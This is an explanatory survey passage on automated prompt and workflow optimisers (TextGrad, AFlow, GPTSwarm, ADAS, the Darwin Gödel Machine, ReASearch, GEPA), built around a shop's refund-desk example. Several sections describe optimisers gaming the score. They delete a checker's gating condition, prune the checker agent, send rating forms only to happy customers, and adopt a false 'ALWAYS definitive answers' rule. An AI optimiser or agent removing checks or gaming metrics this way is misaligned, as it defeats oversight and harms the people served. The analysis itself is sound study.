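TextGrad collects the criticisms in a list where calculus would add numbers, and it joins the lists together when it works on a batch of tasks. The update, $v_{\text{new}} = \text{TGD.step}(v,\ \partial\mathcal{L}/\partial v)$, where TGD stands for textual gradient descent, is one more model call that rewrites the text to take account of the criticisms. This call can also include earlier versions of the text, in imitation of momentum, a technique that carries part of the previous step into the next. A graph with $n$ arrows needs at most $n$ extra model calls per pass to produce the criticisms.

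### One backward pass at the support desk

Suppose a customer has used a kettle twice, finds it too loud and wants a refund. The shop refunds only unopened goods. The replier's prompt, $p_1$, produces the draft $d$: "We can't refund opened goods." The checker's prompt, $p_2$, produces the verdict $c$: "Pass." The customer gives two stars. An LLM judge then reads the draft, the verdict and the rating, and writes the evaluation $\mathcal{L}$: "Two stars. The customer got a flat refusal with no alternative, and the checker let it through."

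The draft has two successors, because both the checker and the judge read it. It therefore collects two criticisms.

| Step | Result | Invented text |
|---|---|---|
| Criticise the verdict | $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial c$ | "The checker should have sent back such an abrupt refusal." |
| Criticise the draft, using the evaluation | part of $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial d$ | "Apologise and offer the customer something." |
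| Criticise the draft, using the criticism of the verdict | rest of $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial d$ | "Mention any grounds for an exception, so the checker can consider them." |
| Criticise the checker's prompt | $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial p_2$ | "Tell the checker to question refusals as well as refunds." |
| Criticise the replier's prompt | $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial p_1$ | "Tell the replier to look for exceptions and to be kinder." |
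| Update the checker's prompt | line added to $p_2$ | "Send back any refusal that doesn't consider an exception." |
| Update the replier's prompt | line added to $p_1$ | "Before refusing, look for grounds for an exception. If there are none, apologise and suggest an alternative." |

The advice to apologise and suggest an alternative is good. But the refusal was correct, and both prompts now push the system to look for ways round the policy. Each criticism is a reasonable response to the one before it. The problem began with the evaluation, which explained the lost stars but did not cover whether the customer was entitled to a refund.

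### What TextGrad achieved

In the 2024 preprint, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used GPT-4o to criticise and rewrite prompts for the weaker GPT-3.5. Each run took twelve steps with three training examples per step. They compared the results with those of a DSPy optimiser that adds as many as eight worked examples to the prompt.

| Task | Starting prompt | DSPy, worked examples | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
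| Object Counting | 77.8% | 84.9% | 91.9% |
| Word Sorting | 76.7% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| GSM8K | 72.9% | 81.1% | 81.1% |

TextGrad can also improve a single answer instead of a prompt. On LeetCode Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, GPT-4o solved 23% in one attempt, 31% with an earlier method called Reflexion and 36% with TextGrad. On GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, TextGrad raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 51% to 55%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also used the method to design molecules and plan radiotherapy. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *Optimizing generative AI by backpropagating language model feedback*.

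These results show that the whole procedure works, but not how much of the gain comes from the criticisms. On GPQA, TextGrad revised each answer three times and took a majority vote over all the versions, while the baseline had only one attempt. Voting alone might account for some of those four points. In the prompt experiments, TextGrad adopted a new prompt only if it did better on a validation set, a check that ordinary gradient descent doesn't make after each step.

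### What a criticism lacks

Yuksekgonul and colleagues themselves describe gradients as "a metaphor" for textual feedback. A true gradient $g$ has a direction, a magnitude and a local guarantee. For a small step size $\alpha$,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta - \alpha g) \approx \mathcal{L}(\theta) - \alpha \lVert g \rVert^2$$

The last term can't be negative, so a small enough step will reduce the loss unless the gradient is zero.

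A criticism gives the optimiser a rough direction, since "be kinder" rules out some edits and suggests others. But Acharya and colleagues point out that textual gradients can't be averaged like vectors. Suppose one ticket produces "keep replies short" and another produces "explain the policy in full". Numerical gradients would partly cancel and leave an average, but with text the optimiser model has to choose one, include both or invent a compromise. Instead of averaging, Acharya and colleagues' optimiser shows the model its last five criticisms, with the gain in score that followed each.

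A written criticism has no magnitude to indicate whether to change one word or rewrite the whole prompt. Pryzant and colleagues left the size of each edit to the model.

Textual gradients also lack the local guarantee, because no edit to a prompt is arbitrarily small. The GSM8K phrases from Yang and colleagues show how much a few words can matter. The chain rule, which is exact in calculus, is less reliable in TextGrad. Each link is a model's feedback on the previous feedback, so a mistake near the loss can affect everything upstream. *TextualVerifier* (2025) notes that TextGrad has no built-in check on its reasoning and adds one: a model generates several versions of each reasoning step and takes a majority vote. Applying this check to the loss raised TextGrad's result from 68.2% to 70.4%.

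### Training on wrong answers

In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether textual gradients behave like gradients in practice. The team began with a project that took the analogy for granted, and tried many versions of it before questioning the analogy.

They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three tasks: GPQA, a set of logic puzzles called Web of Lies, and Multistep Arithmetic, which involves made-up operators. Each run used 30 training questions and took ten steps. For most settings, they ran 35 trials. In 30 of them, every new prompt replaced the old one, as in gradient descent. In the other five, the optimiser wrote three new prompts at each step and adopted the best only if it beat the old prompt on validation questions.

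If criticisms worked like gradients, wrong answers in the training feedback should make the prompt worse. Melcer and colleagues replaced the correct answers with wrong ones, for example by moving to the next multiple-choice option. They found no significant fall in test accuracy in twelve comparisons across the three tasks. Leaving the answers out did lower accuracy, but only on Web of Lies and only without validation.

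Gradient descent will also fit a small training set more and more closely if it runs for long enough, including any wrong answers. Melcer and colleagues ran 100 steps with textual gradients, covering the same 30 questions ten times. Training accuracy stayed about the same after the first pass, and prompts trained on wrong answers did not lead the model to give them.

They then replaced the backward chain of criticisms with a single call that wrote a new prompt directly from the graded answers. The chain did significantly better than the single call in one of six comparisons, on Web of Lies without validation, and there was no significant difference in the other five.

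Melcer and colleagues think the optimiser mostly supplies general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers within the length limit. This would explain why wrong answers did so little harm, since the advice is useful whichever answer prompted it. The feedback still had some value. On Web of Lies without validation, and on Multistep Arithmetic with or without validation, prompts written from feedback beat prompts that the model had improved without seeing any data.

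One of their most successful prompts contained a false instruction. In Web of Lies, the right answer is occasionally "unknown", because the clues don't settle whether a character is lying, but the model gave this answer too often. In one run, the LLM judge supplying the evaluations wrongly told the optimiser that a puzzle had a definite answer for all three characters. This became a general rule in the criticism, and the new prompt stated that the puzzles are "ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". Accuracy rose because "unknown" is rarely correct. When the evaluation used the true answers, the prompts usually contained milder advice, such as to try several approaches before concluding "unknown", which was more accurate but scored lower.

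The study also examined why validation sometimes helped. In the setting that had produced this prompt, writing five candidates at each step and choosing the best did significantly better than accepting every new prompt, but writing one candidate and checking it did not. The gain there seems to have come more from extra chances to find a good prompt than from rejecting bad ones.

The study covered only one model, and the settings with validation had so few trials that each test had only a 12% chance of detecting even a large effect. For the main comparisons without validation, the chance was 79%. The tests could easily have missed small differences. Still, a system that really followed gradients should perform much worse when given wrong answers, and the 30-trial runs would probably have shown this.

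### Treating prompt optimisation as search

Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, take these findings as a reason to treat prompt optimisation as a search among candidates, with no gradient to follow. They cite Melcer and colleagues as showing that the gains come from exploration and validated selection, although that study found validation helpful only in some settings. Zhu and colleagues compared three ways of writing the candidates:

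- Residual search gives a model the best prompt so far and a summary of its errors, and samples new versions at a setting that makes the wording more varied.
- A genetic algorithm combines and alters prompts much as EvoPrompt does, but the model also reads the error summaries.
- SAGE uses several agents. One writes and runs code to look for patterns in the errors, others check how common each pattern is, and others write new prompts to fix the patterns they have confirmed.

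Each strategy ran for ten rounds, with three candidate prompts per round. DeepSeek-V3.1 did the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the prompts. In Formula, the model turns descriptions of financial formulas into code. In FiNER, it classifies financial terms, and in AppWorld, it completes tasks across several apps. The scores for the three strategies are averages over three runs.

| Method | Formula | FiNER | AppWorld |
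|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 67.5% | 70.7% | 63.7% |
| GEPA | 71.5% | 73.5% | 64.9% |
| Residual search | 85.5% | **77.5%** | 78.0% |
| Genetic algorithm | 85.5% | 76.2% | **79.8%** |
| SAGE | **86.5%** | 76.5% | 79.2% |

Each strategy came first on one benchmark. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the type of error, arguing that a detailed diagnosis helps on Formula because one reasoning mistake leads to another, while AppWorld's errors are more procedural. That may be right, but the winning margins are one point or less and could be due to chance. The large gap between GEPA and the new strategies is hard to interpret because Zhu and colleagues name the optimiser model only for their own three strategies.

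They also measured whether prompts with similar meanings get similar scores, which is close to the local guarantee. For pairs of prompts close in meaning (0.1 apart on their scale), the estimated correlation between scores was 0.86 on FiNER and about 0.56 on the other two benchmarks. At a distance of 0.3, it was 0.64 on FiNER but below 0.2 on the others. A small edit therefore tends to preserve much of a prompt's performance, but the correlation doesn't show which edit will improve it.

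Acharya and colleagues give a formal condition under which search can work without a slope to follow. Suppose that, from any prompt not already close to the best possible, each edit has at least a probability $p$ of being an improvement. If the optimiser keeps $W$ prompts and tries $k$ edits of each, the chance that at least one edit helps is at least

$$1 - (1-p)^{Wk}$$

With $p = 0.1$, four prompts and three edits of each, this comes to about 72%. The guarantee depends on the optimiser model making improvements at that rate and on testing that can detect them.

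### What a written diagnosis adds

All three of Zhu and colleagues' strategies use error summaries, so comparing them doesn't show whether diagnosis helps. Acharya and colleagues tested this more directly by adding criticism to a simple method that generates several prompts and picks the best. Accuracy rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points.

The main argument for written feedback is that it contains information a score leaves out, such as which part of a run went wrong. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) work out when this extra information helps. Three of the six researchers, Ching-An Cheng, Allen Nie and Adith Swaminathan, had earlier built Trace, a system related to TextGrad, and presented it in *Trace is the Next AutoDiff*.

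In their model, a learner repeatedly chooses an action $a$ and receives written feedback $o$. The action also earns a reward, but the learner never sees it. A hypothesis $\eta$ is a description of the problem that is complete enough to determine both the reward and the feedback for every action. The learner's job is to eliminate hypotheses, and the proof needs three conditions:

1. For any hypothesis, the learner can work out the reward of each action.
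2. The learner has a verifier, $\ell(a, o, \eta)$, which returns zero if the hypothesis fits the feedback and a penalty of up to one if it doesn't.
3. The feedback is unbiased, which means that on average the true hypothesis fits it at least as well as any other.

Xu and colleagues measure the difficulty of a problem by its "transfer eluder dimension". Roughly, this is the largest number of actions the learner could try in a row while hypotheses that fit all the earlier feedback still disagree about the next reward. It depends heavily on the kind of feedback. Suppose the learner is looking for a hidden solution with $L$ steps and $n$ options for each step. Ignoring constant factors, the dimension grows as follows:

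| Feedback | Growth | With 10 options and 4 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is correct | $n^L$ | 10,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | $nL$ | 40 |
| The correction for the first wrong step | $L$ | 4 |
| The full solution | 1 | 1 |

With only a score, the learner has to try whole combinations. If it knows where the first mistake is, it can try up to ten options for that step until it is fixed, then move on, which takes at most about forty attempts in total.

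Under the three conditions, the average reward of Xu and colleagues' algorithm approaches the best possible. They also prove that, with suitable feedback, learning from text is no harder than learning from rewards. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) uses the same result to justify written critiques in weight training. However, if the feedback is random text, the dimension is infinite, so the learner may never find the solution.

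The false instruction in Web of Lies is an example of feedback that breaks the third condition, because the judge's comment fitted the hypothesis that every puzzle has a definite answer better than it fitted the truth. The experiments with wrong answers raise a different doubt, that written feedback may contain a lot of information the optimiser model never uses. A learner that relied on the content of its feedback about each question should have done worse when that feedback was false, but Melcer and colleagues' optimiser mostly did not.

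Xu and colleagues tested their algorithm on games such as Battleship and Minesweeper, where feedback reveals facts about a hidden board. Criticism is probably most useful when it gives the optimiser model new information like this. A compiler's error message or GEPA's list of missing documents does so, but advice to reason carefully does not.

The theory also assumes that the feedback is about the reward the learner should maximise. At the support desk, the feedback is about stars, so even a perfectly accurate diagnosis would only help the optimiser earn more stars.

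## How do optimisers change workflows and tools?

Workflow optimisers change the control flow $C$ as well as the prompts $\Pi$. They can add a model call, reorder the steps, repeat a step until it succeeds or delete a component, and some write new tools. The optimisers described so far change only the prompts. At the support desk, their new prompts might make the replier more generous or the checker more lenient, but the checker would still read each draft, and the code would still pay only refunds the checker had approved.

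Some failures have little to do with how a prompt is worded. A model that makes mistakes in long arithmetic will probably gain more from a step that runs a Python program than from an instruction to be careful. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025), one motive for the research is that even the best prompts can't make up for a badly arranged system.

### AFlow

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a workflow as a set of nodes connected by edges. Each node is one model call, with a choice of model, a prompt, an output format and a temperature, which controls how random the output is. The edges are ordinary Python code that determines which node runs next and what it receives. Other researchers had used plain graphs, which cannot easily express "repeat until the tests pass" or "run this step only if the refund is above £100".

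A search over all of these settings would be enormous, so AFlow fixes the model, temperature and format. It searches over the prompts, the code and a small library of operators, which are ready-made combinations of nodes:

- Generate writes an answer or a program.
- Format puts an answer into the required form.
- Review and Revise criticises an answer and then rewrites it.
- Ensemble compares several answers and picks one.
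- Test runs a program on sample tests and has the model repair it if it fails.
- Programmer has the model write Python code for the problem and runs it.
- Custom is a plain model call with whatever prompt the optimiser model writes.

The optimiser model may write prompts only for the Custom operator, because the other operators have built-in prompts that it must not change. It can still leave any of those operators out of the workflow.

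AFlow explores these possibilities with a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. Such a program builds a tree of possible moves and spends most of its effort on the promising branches. In AFlow, each point in the tree is a complete workflow, and each branch is an edit. The search starts from a blank template that makes a single model call. AFlow runs this template five times on the validation tasks and keeps the tasks where the score varied most, since these are the most likely to separate a good edit from a bad one. (The drawback is that an edit could break tasks that the template always solved, and the search wouldn't notice.) Each round then has four steps:

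1. **Selection.** AFlow draws a workflow to edit from the three best so far and the blank template.
2. **Expansion.** The optimiser model reads that workflow, the results of earlier edits to it and a log of its wrong answers, then makes one change to the code or a prompt.
3. **Evaluation.** AFlow runs the new workflow five times on the validation tasks and averages the scores.
4. **Backpropagation.** AFlow records the edit, the score and whether it beat the parent's. It stores this with the parent, so that the optimiser model can read it the next time AFlow selects that workflow. Nothing here involves the gradients of neural-network backpropagation.

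The search ends after twenty rounds, or earlier if the top workflows stop improving. For selection, a workflow with score $s_i$ has the probability

$$P(i) = \lambda\cdot\frac{1}{n} + (1-\lambda)\cdot\frac{e^{\alpha(s_i - s_{\max})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\alpha(s_j - s_{\max})}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of workflows in the draw and $s_{\max}$ is the best score among them. The first term gives every workflow an equal chance, and the second favours high scores. The main text sets $\lambda$ to 0.2 and $\alpha$ to 0.4, but the appendix swaps these values.

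### Three rounds of a real search

Zhang and colleagues published the log of a search on MATH, a set of competition problems, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the optimiser model. These are the rounds that led to the best workflow, along with one that failed:

| Round | Parent | Edit | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Blank template | 48.7% |
| 2 | 1 | Add Programmer, then a Custom step to refine and format the answer | 52.4% |
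| 3 | 2 | Add Ensemble to choose among several solutions | 52.8% |
| 5 | 3 | Add a detailed step-by-step solution for Ensemble to compare with the others | 55.1% |
| 8 | 1 | Add Ensemble to the blank template | 43.4% |

In round 2, AFlow could select only the template. The optimiser model added a step that runs Python and wrote a prompt that also required the final answer to appear in a LaTeX box. The model's input did not include the scorer's rules, so the model must have inferred the box requirement from the logs. The score rose, and AFlow recorded the change as a success under the template. In round 3, AFlow selected the new workflow and added an ensemble, which raised the score slightly.

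The next draw was among the workflows from rounds 1, 2 and 3. Their chances of being picked were 14%, 40% and 45% if the formula uses scores as percentages, but about a third each if it uses them as fractions between 0 and 1. Round 5 started from round 3's workflow and produced the best score in the log. Its workflow makes at least six model calls per problem, compared with the template's one. It runs a program and writes up the result, writes three other solutions, and picks one of the four.

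Some of the steps on this path may have been luck. Every score in the log is a whole multiple of 1/595, which fits 119 problems run five times each, so the gain in round 3 amounts to two more correct answers out of 595. Judging by its own descriptions, the optimiser model also made practically the same edit to round 2's workflow three times, with scores of 52.8%, 47.2% and 52.4%. The code probably differed each time, but AFlow's record would list one edit as a success and two as failures, and the optimiser model would read that record before its next attempt.

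The same caution applies to explanations of the results. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor score in round 8 partly to the removal of the Programmer operator, but that round started from the blank template, which did not include that operator. They also mention that round 8 lacked the strict formatting rule from round 2, which seems a better explanation.

### What AFlow gained and what it cost

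In the main experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited the workflows and GPT-4o-mini ran them. The benchmarks cover questions about texts (HotpotQA and DROP), programming (HumanEval and MBPP) and maths. Self-consistency, which samples five answers with reasoning and picks the most common one, was the strongest hand-designed method on average. ADAS is a rival workflow optimiser.

| Method | HotpotQA | DROP | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH | Average |
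|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct call | 68.1 | 68.3 | 87.0 | 71.8 | 92.7 | 48.6 | 72.8 |
| Self-consistency | 68.9 | 78.8 | 91.6 | 73.6 | 92.7 | 50.4 | 76.0 |
| ADAS | 64.5 | 76.6 | 82.4 | 53.4 | 90.8 | 35.4 | 67.2 |
| AFlow | 73.5 | 80.6 | 94.7 | 83.4 | 93.5 | 56.2 | 80.3 |

The paper's headline gain of 5.7% over hand-designed methods is relative, and equals 4.3 points in the average score. Part of the gain may come from how answers are formatted. The best workflow for HotpotQA samples three answers, picks one, and cuts it to a bare name or phrase. The benchmark's F1 score measures overlap with a short reference answer, so trimming raises the score even when the reasoning is no better.

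AFlow's workflows also let cheap models match more expensive ones, at 2024 prices. On HumanEval, a direct call to GPT-4o solved 93.9% of the test problems for $0.64, while DeepSeek-V2.5 solved the same share for $0.03 using a workflow AFlow found. On the same model, however, a workflow costs more than a direct call. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 87.0% to 94.7% with a workflow, and the cost rose from about $0.022 to $0.051.

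These figures exclude the cost of the search. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports that one twenty-round AFlow search on a different kind of task cost about $44. If a search on HumanEval cost the same, the savings from switching from GPT-4o to DeepSeek would cover it after about seventy passes through the test problems. A busy support desk would easily reach that volume, but a one-off job would not recover the cost.

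Newer systems still use the same four-step search. *HierFlow* (2026) divides a task into subtasks and runs a small tree search to find the code for each one.

### Learning which agents should be connected

Zhuge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *GPTSwarm*, keep a fixed set of agents and search over the connections between them. With $d$ possible connections there are $2^d$ combinations, too many to test one by one. GPTSwarm therefore gives each possible edge a probability $\theta_i$, samples graphs according to those probabilities and scores them on tasks. It then adjusts the probabilities with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm:

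$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} u(G_k)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(G_k)$$

$M$ is the number of sampled graphs, $u(G_k)$ is the score of graph $G_k$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Unlike TextGrad's gradient, this is a true numerical gradient, but it applies to the edge probabilities, not to text. For a single edge, the gradient term is $1/\theta_i$ when the graph includes the edge and $-1/(1-\theta_i)$ when it doesn't.

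Suppose the shop's edge from the policy checker back to the replier has a probability of 0.5. Two sampled graphs include it and earn star ratings of 0.7 and 0.6, while two others leave it out and earn 0.9 and 0.8. The average of the four terms is $(1.4 + 1.2 - 1.8 - 1.6)/4 = -0.2$. With a step size of 0.4, the probability falls to 0.42. After enough rounds like this one, the replier would hardly ever receive the checker's objections.

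Zhuge and colleagues tested the method on small crosswords, connecting three kinds of agent that all used GPT-3.5-Turbo. Ten rounds of training raised the share of correct words from 0.465 to 0.575. The trained graphs also had more edges, so the team tested random graphs with the same number of edges. These scored 0.510. The choice of edges seems to matter, but the standard errors were between 0.03 and 0.06, and the team used the same twenty puzzles for training and testing.

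In another experiment, half the agents had instructions to give wrong answers to general-knowledge questions, and the group decided each answer by majority vote. After 200 rounds of training, the group scored about as well as a single honest agent, because the optimiser had cut off the agents that were giving wrong answers. The optimiser had no information about which agents were lying and removed whatever lowered the score. At the support desk, it could remove the checker for the same reason.

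*Multi-Agent Design* (2025) finds that GPTSwarm is better at making a fully connected graph cheaper to run, by pruning it, than at improving its answers. The paper proposes a rival method, and in its comparison prompt optimisation improved performance more than GPTSwarm's graph search did.

### Models that program new agents

GPTSwarm can only connect agents that already exist. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) have a model write entire agents in Python. They call the general problem ADAS, though others often use that name for their algorithm, Meta Agent Search. The algorithm starts with an archive of hand-designed agents. In each round, a "meta agent" reads the archive, describes a new design, writes the code and checks twice that the design is novel. The algorithm then tests the new agent on validation tasks, gives the meta agent up to five chances to fix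 errors, and adds the agent to the archive with its score.

The archive keeps weak agents as well as strong ones because a low-scoring design can contain an idea that later proves useful. On ARC, a set of visual puzzles, the best agent combined several kinds of feedback on its draft answers. The ideas behind this design had appeared separately in rounds 5, 11 and 12 but did not succeed immediately.

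The search, in which GPT-4 wrote agents for GPT-3.5 to run, scored 79.4 on DROP, compared with 65.8 for the best hand-designed agent and 69.1 for prompts optimised with OPRO. On a multilingual maths test, the search scored 53.4%, the best hand-designed agent 39.0% and the OPRO prompts 30.6%. The gains were much smaller on science and general-knowledge questions, where the confidence intervals overlapped.

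These results are hard to reconcile with AFlow's table, in which ADAS does worse than a single direct call. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues blame ADAS's archive, which puts every earlier agent into the prompt and so gives the optimiser model a lot of irrelevant code. They may be right, but they ran the comparison for their own competing method and used a newer model for the tasks. That model, GPT-4o-mini, already scored 92.7% on GSM8K in one call, so a workflow had much less room to improve on it than on GPT-3.5.

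### Agents that edit their own code

In ADAS, the meta agent never changes. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the agent that does the tasks also improves itself. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Real systems can't produce such proofs, so the Darwin version uses tests instead.

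The search begins with one coding agent that has a tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the algorithm picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The algorithm then tests the modified agent on a coding benchmark and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

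After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of problems on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, with o3-mini doing the tasks. The model weights never changed, so the improvement came from the surrounding code, which gained better editing tools, ways to handle long inputs and a step in which the agent reviews its own work. The search did better than a version in which the original agent made all the edits and one that always built on the latest agent. However, the same benchmark guided the search and measured the result, so some of the improvement may be specific to those problems.

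The argument that such a system can keep improving itself assumes that getting better at the benchmark also makes an agent better at editing its own code. This is plausible when the benchmark tests programming. The assumption wouldn't hold for the support desk, where learning to answer customers politely doesn't make the replier better at redesigning itself.

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not modify some parts of the system, including the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Its successors have mostly changed how the search runs. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by the performance of all its descendants. Live-SWE-Agent drops the separate search and modifies its own tools while it works on a task, so it uses new tools before anyone has tested them on other tasks.

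### Editing tools and skills

An optimiser can change an agent's tools without changing the order of its steps. The smallest change is to edit the description of what a tool does and when the model should call it. *Learning to Evolve* (2026) represents each tool as a piece of text in a graph and gives three operations on that graph: rewriting the text to help an agent use the tool correctly, removing the tool by cutting the edge that leads to it, and adding new parts to give the system new skills or agents.

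*Maestro* (2025) searches over more of the settings. Each node's configuration covers its model, prompt, tools and control settings, and each edge has an adapter that converts one node's output into the next node's input. The optimiser searches over the configurations and the graph together. At the shop, the search would include the refund tool's maximum payment and the adapter that passes a draft to the checker. If that adapter left out the purchase date, the checker could not apply the thirty-day rule, even though the rule would still be in its prompt.

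Coding agents can also write their own tools, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did when they replaced their simple file editor. A skill file, a less technical alternative, is a document with instructions for one type of job, sometimes accompanied by scripts. The agent loads it only when that job comes up. An optimiser can edit a skill file like any other prompt, but the tests have to include the relevant job. If the shop had a skill file for damaged parcels but no damaged parcels among its validation tickets, a bad edit to that file would not affect the score.

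### A coding agent as the optimiser

In most of these systems, fixed code controls which version to edit, how many tests to run and what to keep, while a model supplies the edits. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives those decisions to a coding agent instead. Its system, ReASearch, provides tools for drawing training examples, testing a prompt on them, getting a validation score and running Python, and the agent chooses what to do next. The agent also keeps a file of notes on what has worked, what has failed and what to try.

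The software still has one safeguard: the validation tool returns only an average score, which helps keep the validation tasks out of the prompt, as in GEPA. At the end, the agent reviews the whole history and either picks a prompt, not necessarily the one with the highest validation score, or writes a new one. Li and colleagues report that the agent's final prompt sometimes did better on the test set than the one with the highest validation score, especially when there were few validation tasks and the scores were noisy.

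ReASearch was compared with GEPA on four benchmarks. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the optimiser model and were allowed the same number of calls to the model under test. The results are averages over three runs.

| Benchmark | Starting prompt | GEPA | ReASearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 46.0% | 50.7% | 52.0% |
| GSM8K | 81.2% | 82.1% | 83.4% |
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 65.8% | 67.6% |
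| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (software tasks) | 35.6% | 42.2% | 53.3% |

The eleven-point lead on Terminal-Bench is substantial, but the other leads are below two points, and on AIME the two methods' ranges overlap. The comparison also doesn't control for how much work each optimiser does. More than 70% of ReASearch's tool calls in prompt optimisation ran Python to analyse results, which GEPA doesn't do. Li and colleagues put the cost of a run at under $20, close to the figure in GEPA's public documentation, so the extra analysis may be worth the money.

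The team observed the agent rechecking lucky scores, going back to earlier versions and retesting cases that had failed. They describe these habits as emerging without a controller. However, the agent's system prompt contained guidance for each type of task, so it's hard to tell how much the agent worked out unaided.

The same agent can also edit programs and machine-learning training code. In packing circles into a fixed space, it slightly improved on the best human results for some numbers of circles. The main change from GEPA for the people running it is that they can no longer read the selection rule in the optimiser's code. They have to check the agent's record to find out why it kept one version and dropped another.

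### Removing a check or adding an action

The shop's program is short enough to show in full:

```python
draft = replier(ticket)
verdict = checker(draft)
for _ in range(2):
    if verdict.passed:
        break
    draft = replier(ticket, verdict.reason)
    verdict = checker(draft)
send(draft)
if verdict.passed and draft.refund > 0:
    pay_refund(draft.refund)
```

If an optimiser deletes `verdict.passed and` from the second-to-last line, the shop will pay every refund that the replier proposes. The checker will still run, its prompt will still contain the whole policy, and its objections will still appear in the record, but they will no longer stop a payment. Customers will probably give more stars. AFlow's instructions allow its optimiser model to make this kind of edit, since it can "add, modify, or delete nodes, parameters, or prompts".

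An edit can also add an action. Suppose the optimiser inserts a step that estimates each customer's mood and sends the rating form only to those who seem happy. The average rating will rise, although no customer has received better help.

Rewording a prompt usually can't do either of these things. A new prompt could tell the checker to pass every draft, which would come close to removing it, but the model might still reject an obviously bad one. A prompt also can't make the replier call a tool that the program doesn't provide. The difference is smaller for an agent that can run any command on a computer, because a few words may be enough to make it do something quite different.

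Hu and colleagues argue that writing agents as readable code makes them easier to debug and audit, and this is true for the refund edit. A programmer comparing the two versions would see the missing words, and an automatic test could submit a draft that the checker rejects and confirm that no money leaves the account. The rating form edit is harder to catch because the added lines would run without errors and break no refund rule. A reviewer would have to think about how the shop calculates its average to see the problem.

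## Do the gains hold on new tasks?

It makes sense to check whether the shop's extra stars carry over to new tickets before asking what they are worth. Some researchers take their held-out tasks from the same collection as the training tasks, and a few use topics that weren't in the training tasks, which is a harder test.

### GEPA's headline results

In the version of their paper for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with three other prompt optimisers and with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of weight training. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and adjusts the model's weights to make the better answers in the group more likely. These are the average test scores over six benchmarks:

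| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | – |
| Trace | – | 56.3 |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | – | 59.1 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each benchmark and GEPA used 3,936 on average, about a sixth as many. The paper's claim of "up to 35x fewer" comes from IFBench, the test of formatting instructions, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. That prompt scored 38.6%, less than two points above the unoptimised system.

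GEPA's six-point average lead over GRPO comes mostly from two benchmarks that involve searching for documents. It led by 19 points on HotpotQA and by about 14 on HoVer, where a system checks claims against several documents. A page of advice on writing search queries could plausibly help a lot with these tasks. On the AIME-2025 maths problems, GRPO scored 38% and GEPA 32%. In the main comparison, GRPO trained only a small set of added weights, using a technique called LoRA that needs less compute, but Agrawal and colleagues report a similar result from training all the weights.

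The abstract also claims a lead of "over 10%" over MIPROv2, but the averages in the table differ by 7.0 points on Qwen3 8B and 6.6 on GPT-4.1 mini. The 12-point lead the abstract gives as an example comes from AIME-2025 on Qwen3 8B, where MIPROv2 lowered the score from 27.3% to 20.0%.

### Reruns and simpler rivals

Chen ran GEPA again on the same six benchmarks and got similar gains, 11.4 points on Qwen3 8B and 10.9 on GPT-4.1 mini. The lead over MIPROv2 was smaller this time, at 4.9 and 4.3 points. Chen's simple propose-and-select search tied with GEPA on GPT-4.1 mini and was only 0.4 points behind on Qwen3 8B. So GEPA's improvement over the starting prompts appears reliable, but there is weaker evidence that its added complexity helps.

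Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same model and benchmark. On AIME-2025, unoptimised Qwen3 8B scored 27.3% in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments and 47.3% in Chen's. That 20-point difference is larger than any optimiser's gain on AIME in either paper.

Chen also looked at GEPA's losing prompts for GPT-4.1 mini on the task of keeping private details from an outside model. They ran to 6,074 characters and included special cases taken from training rollouts, which, according to Chen, didn't carry over to the different mix of requests in the test. The simple search produced 1,459 characters of prompt text with a more general rule, and scored 94.1% to GEPA's 90.1%. GEPA's detail may have helped on HotpotQA, where GEPA kept a small lead even after Chen gave the simple search six times as many rollouts.

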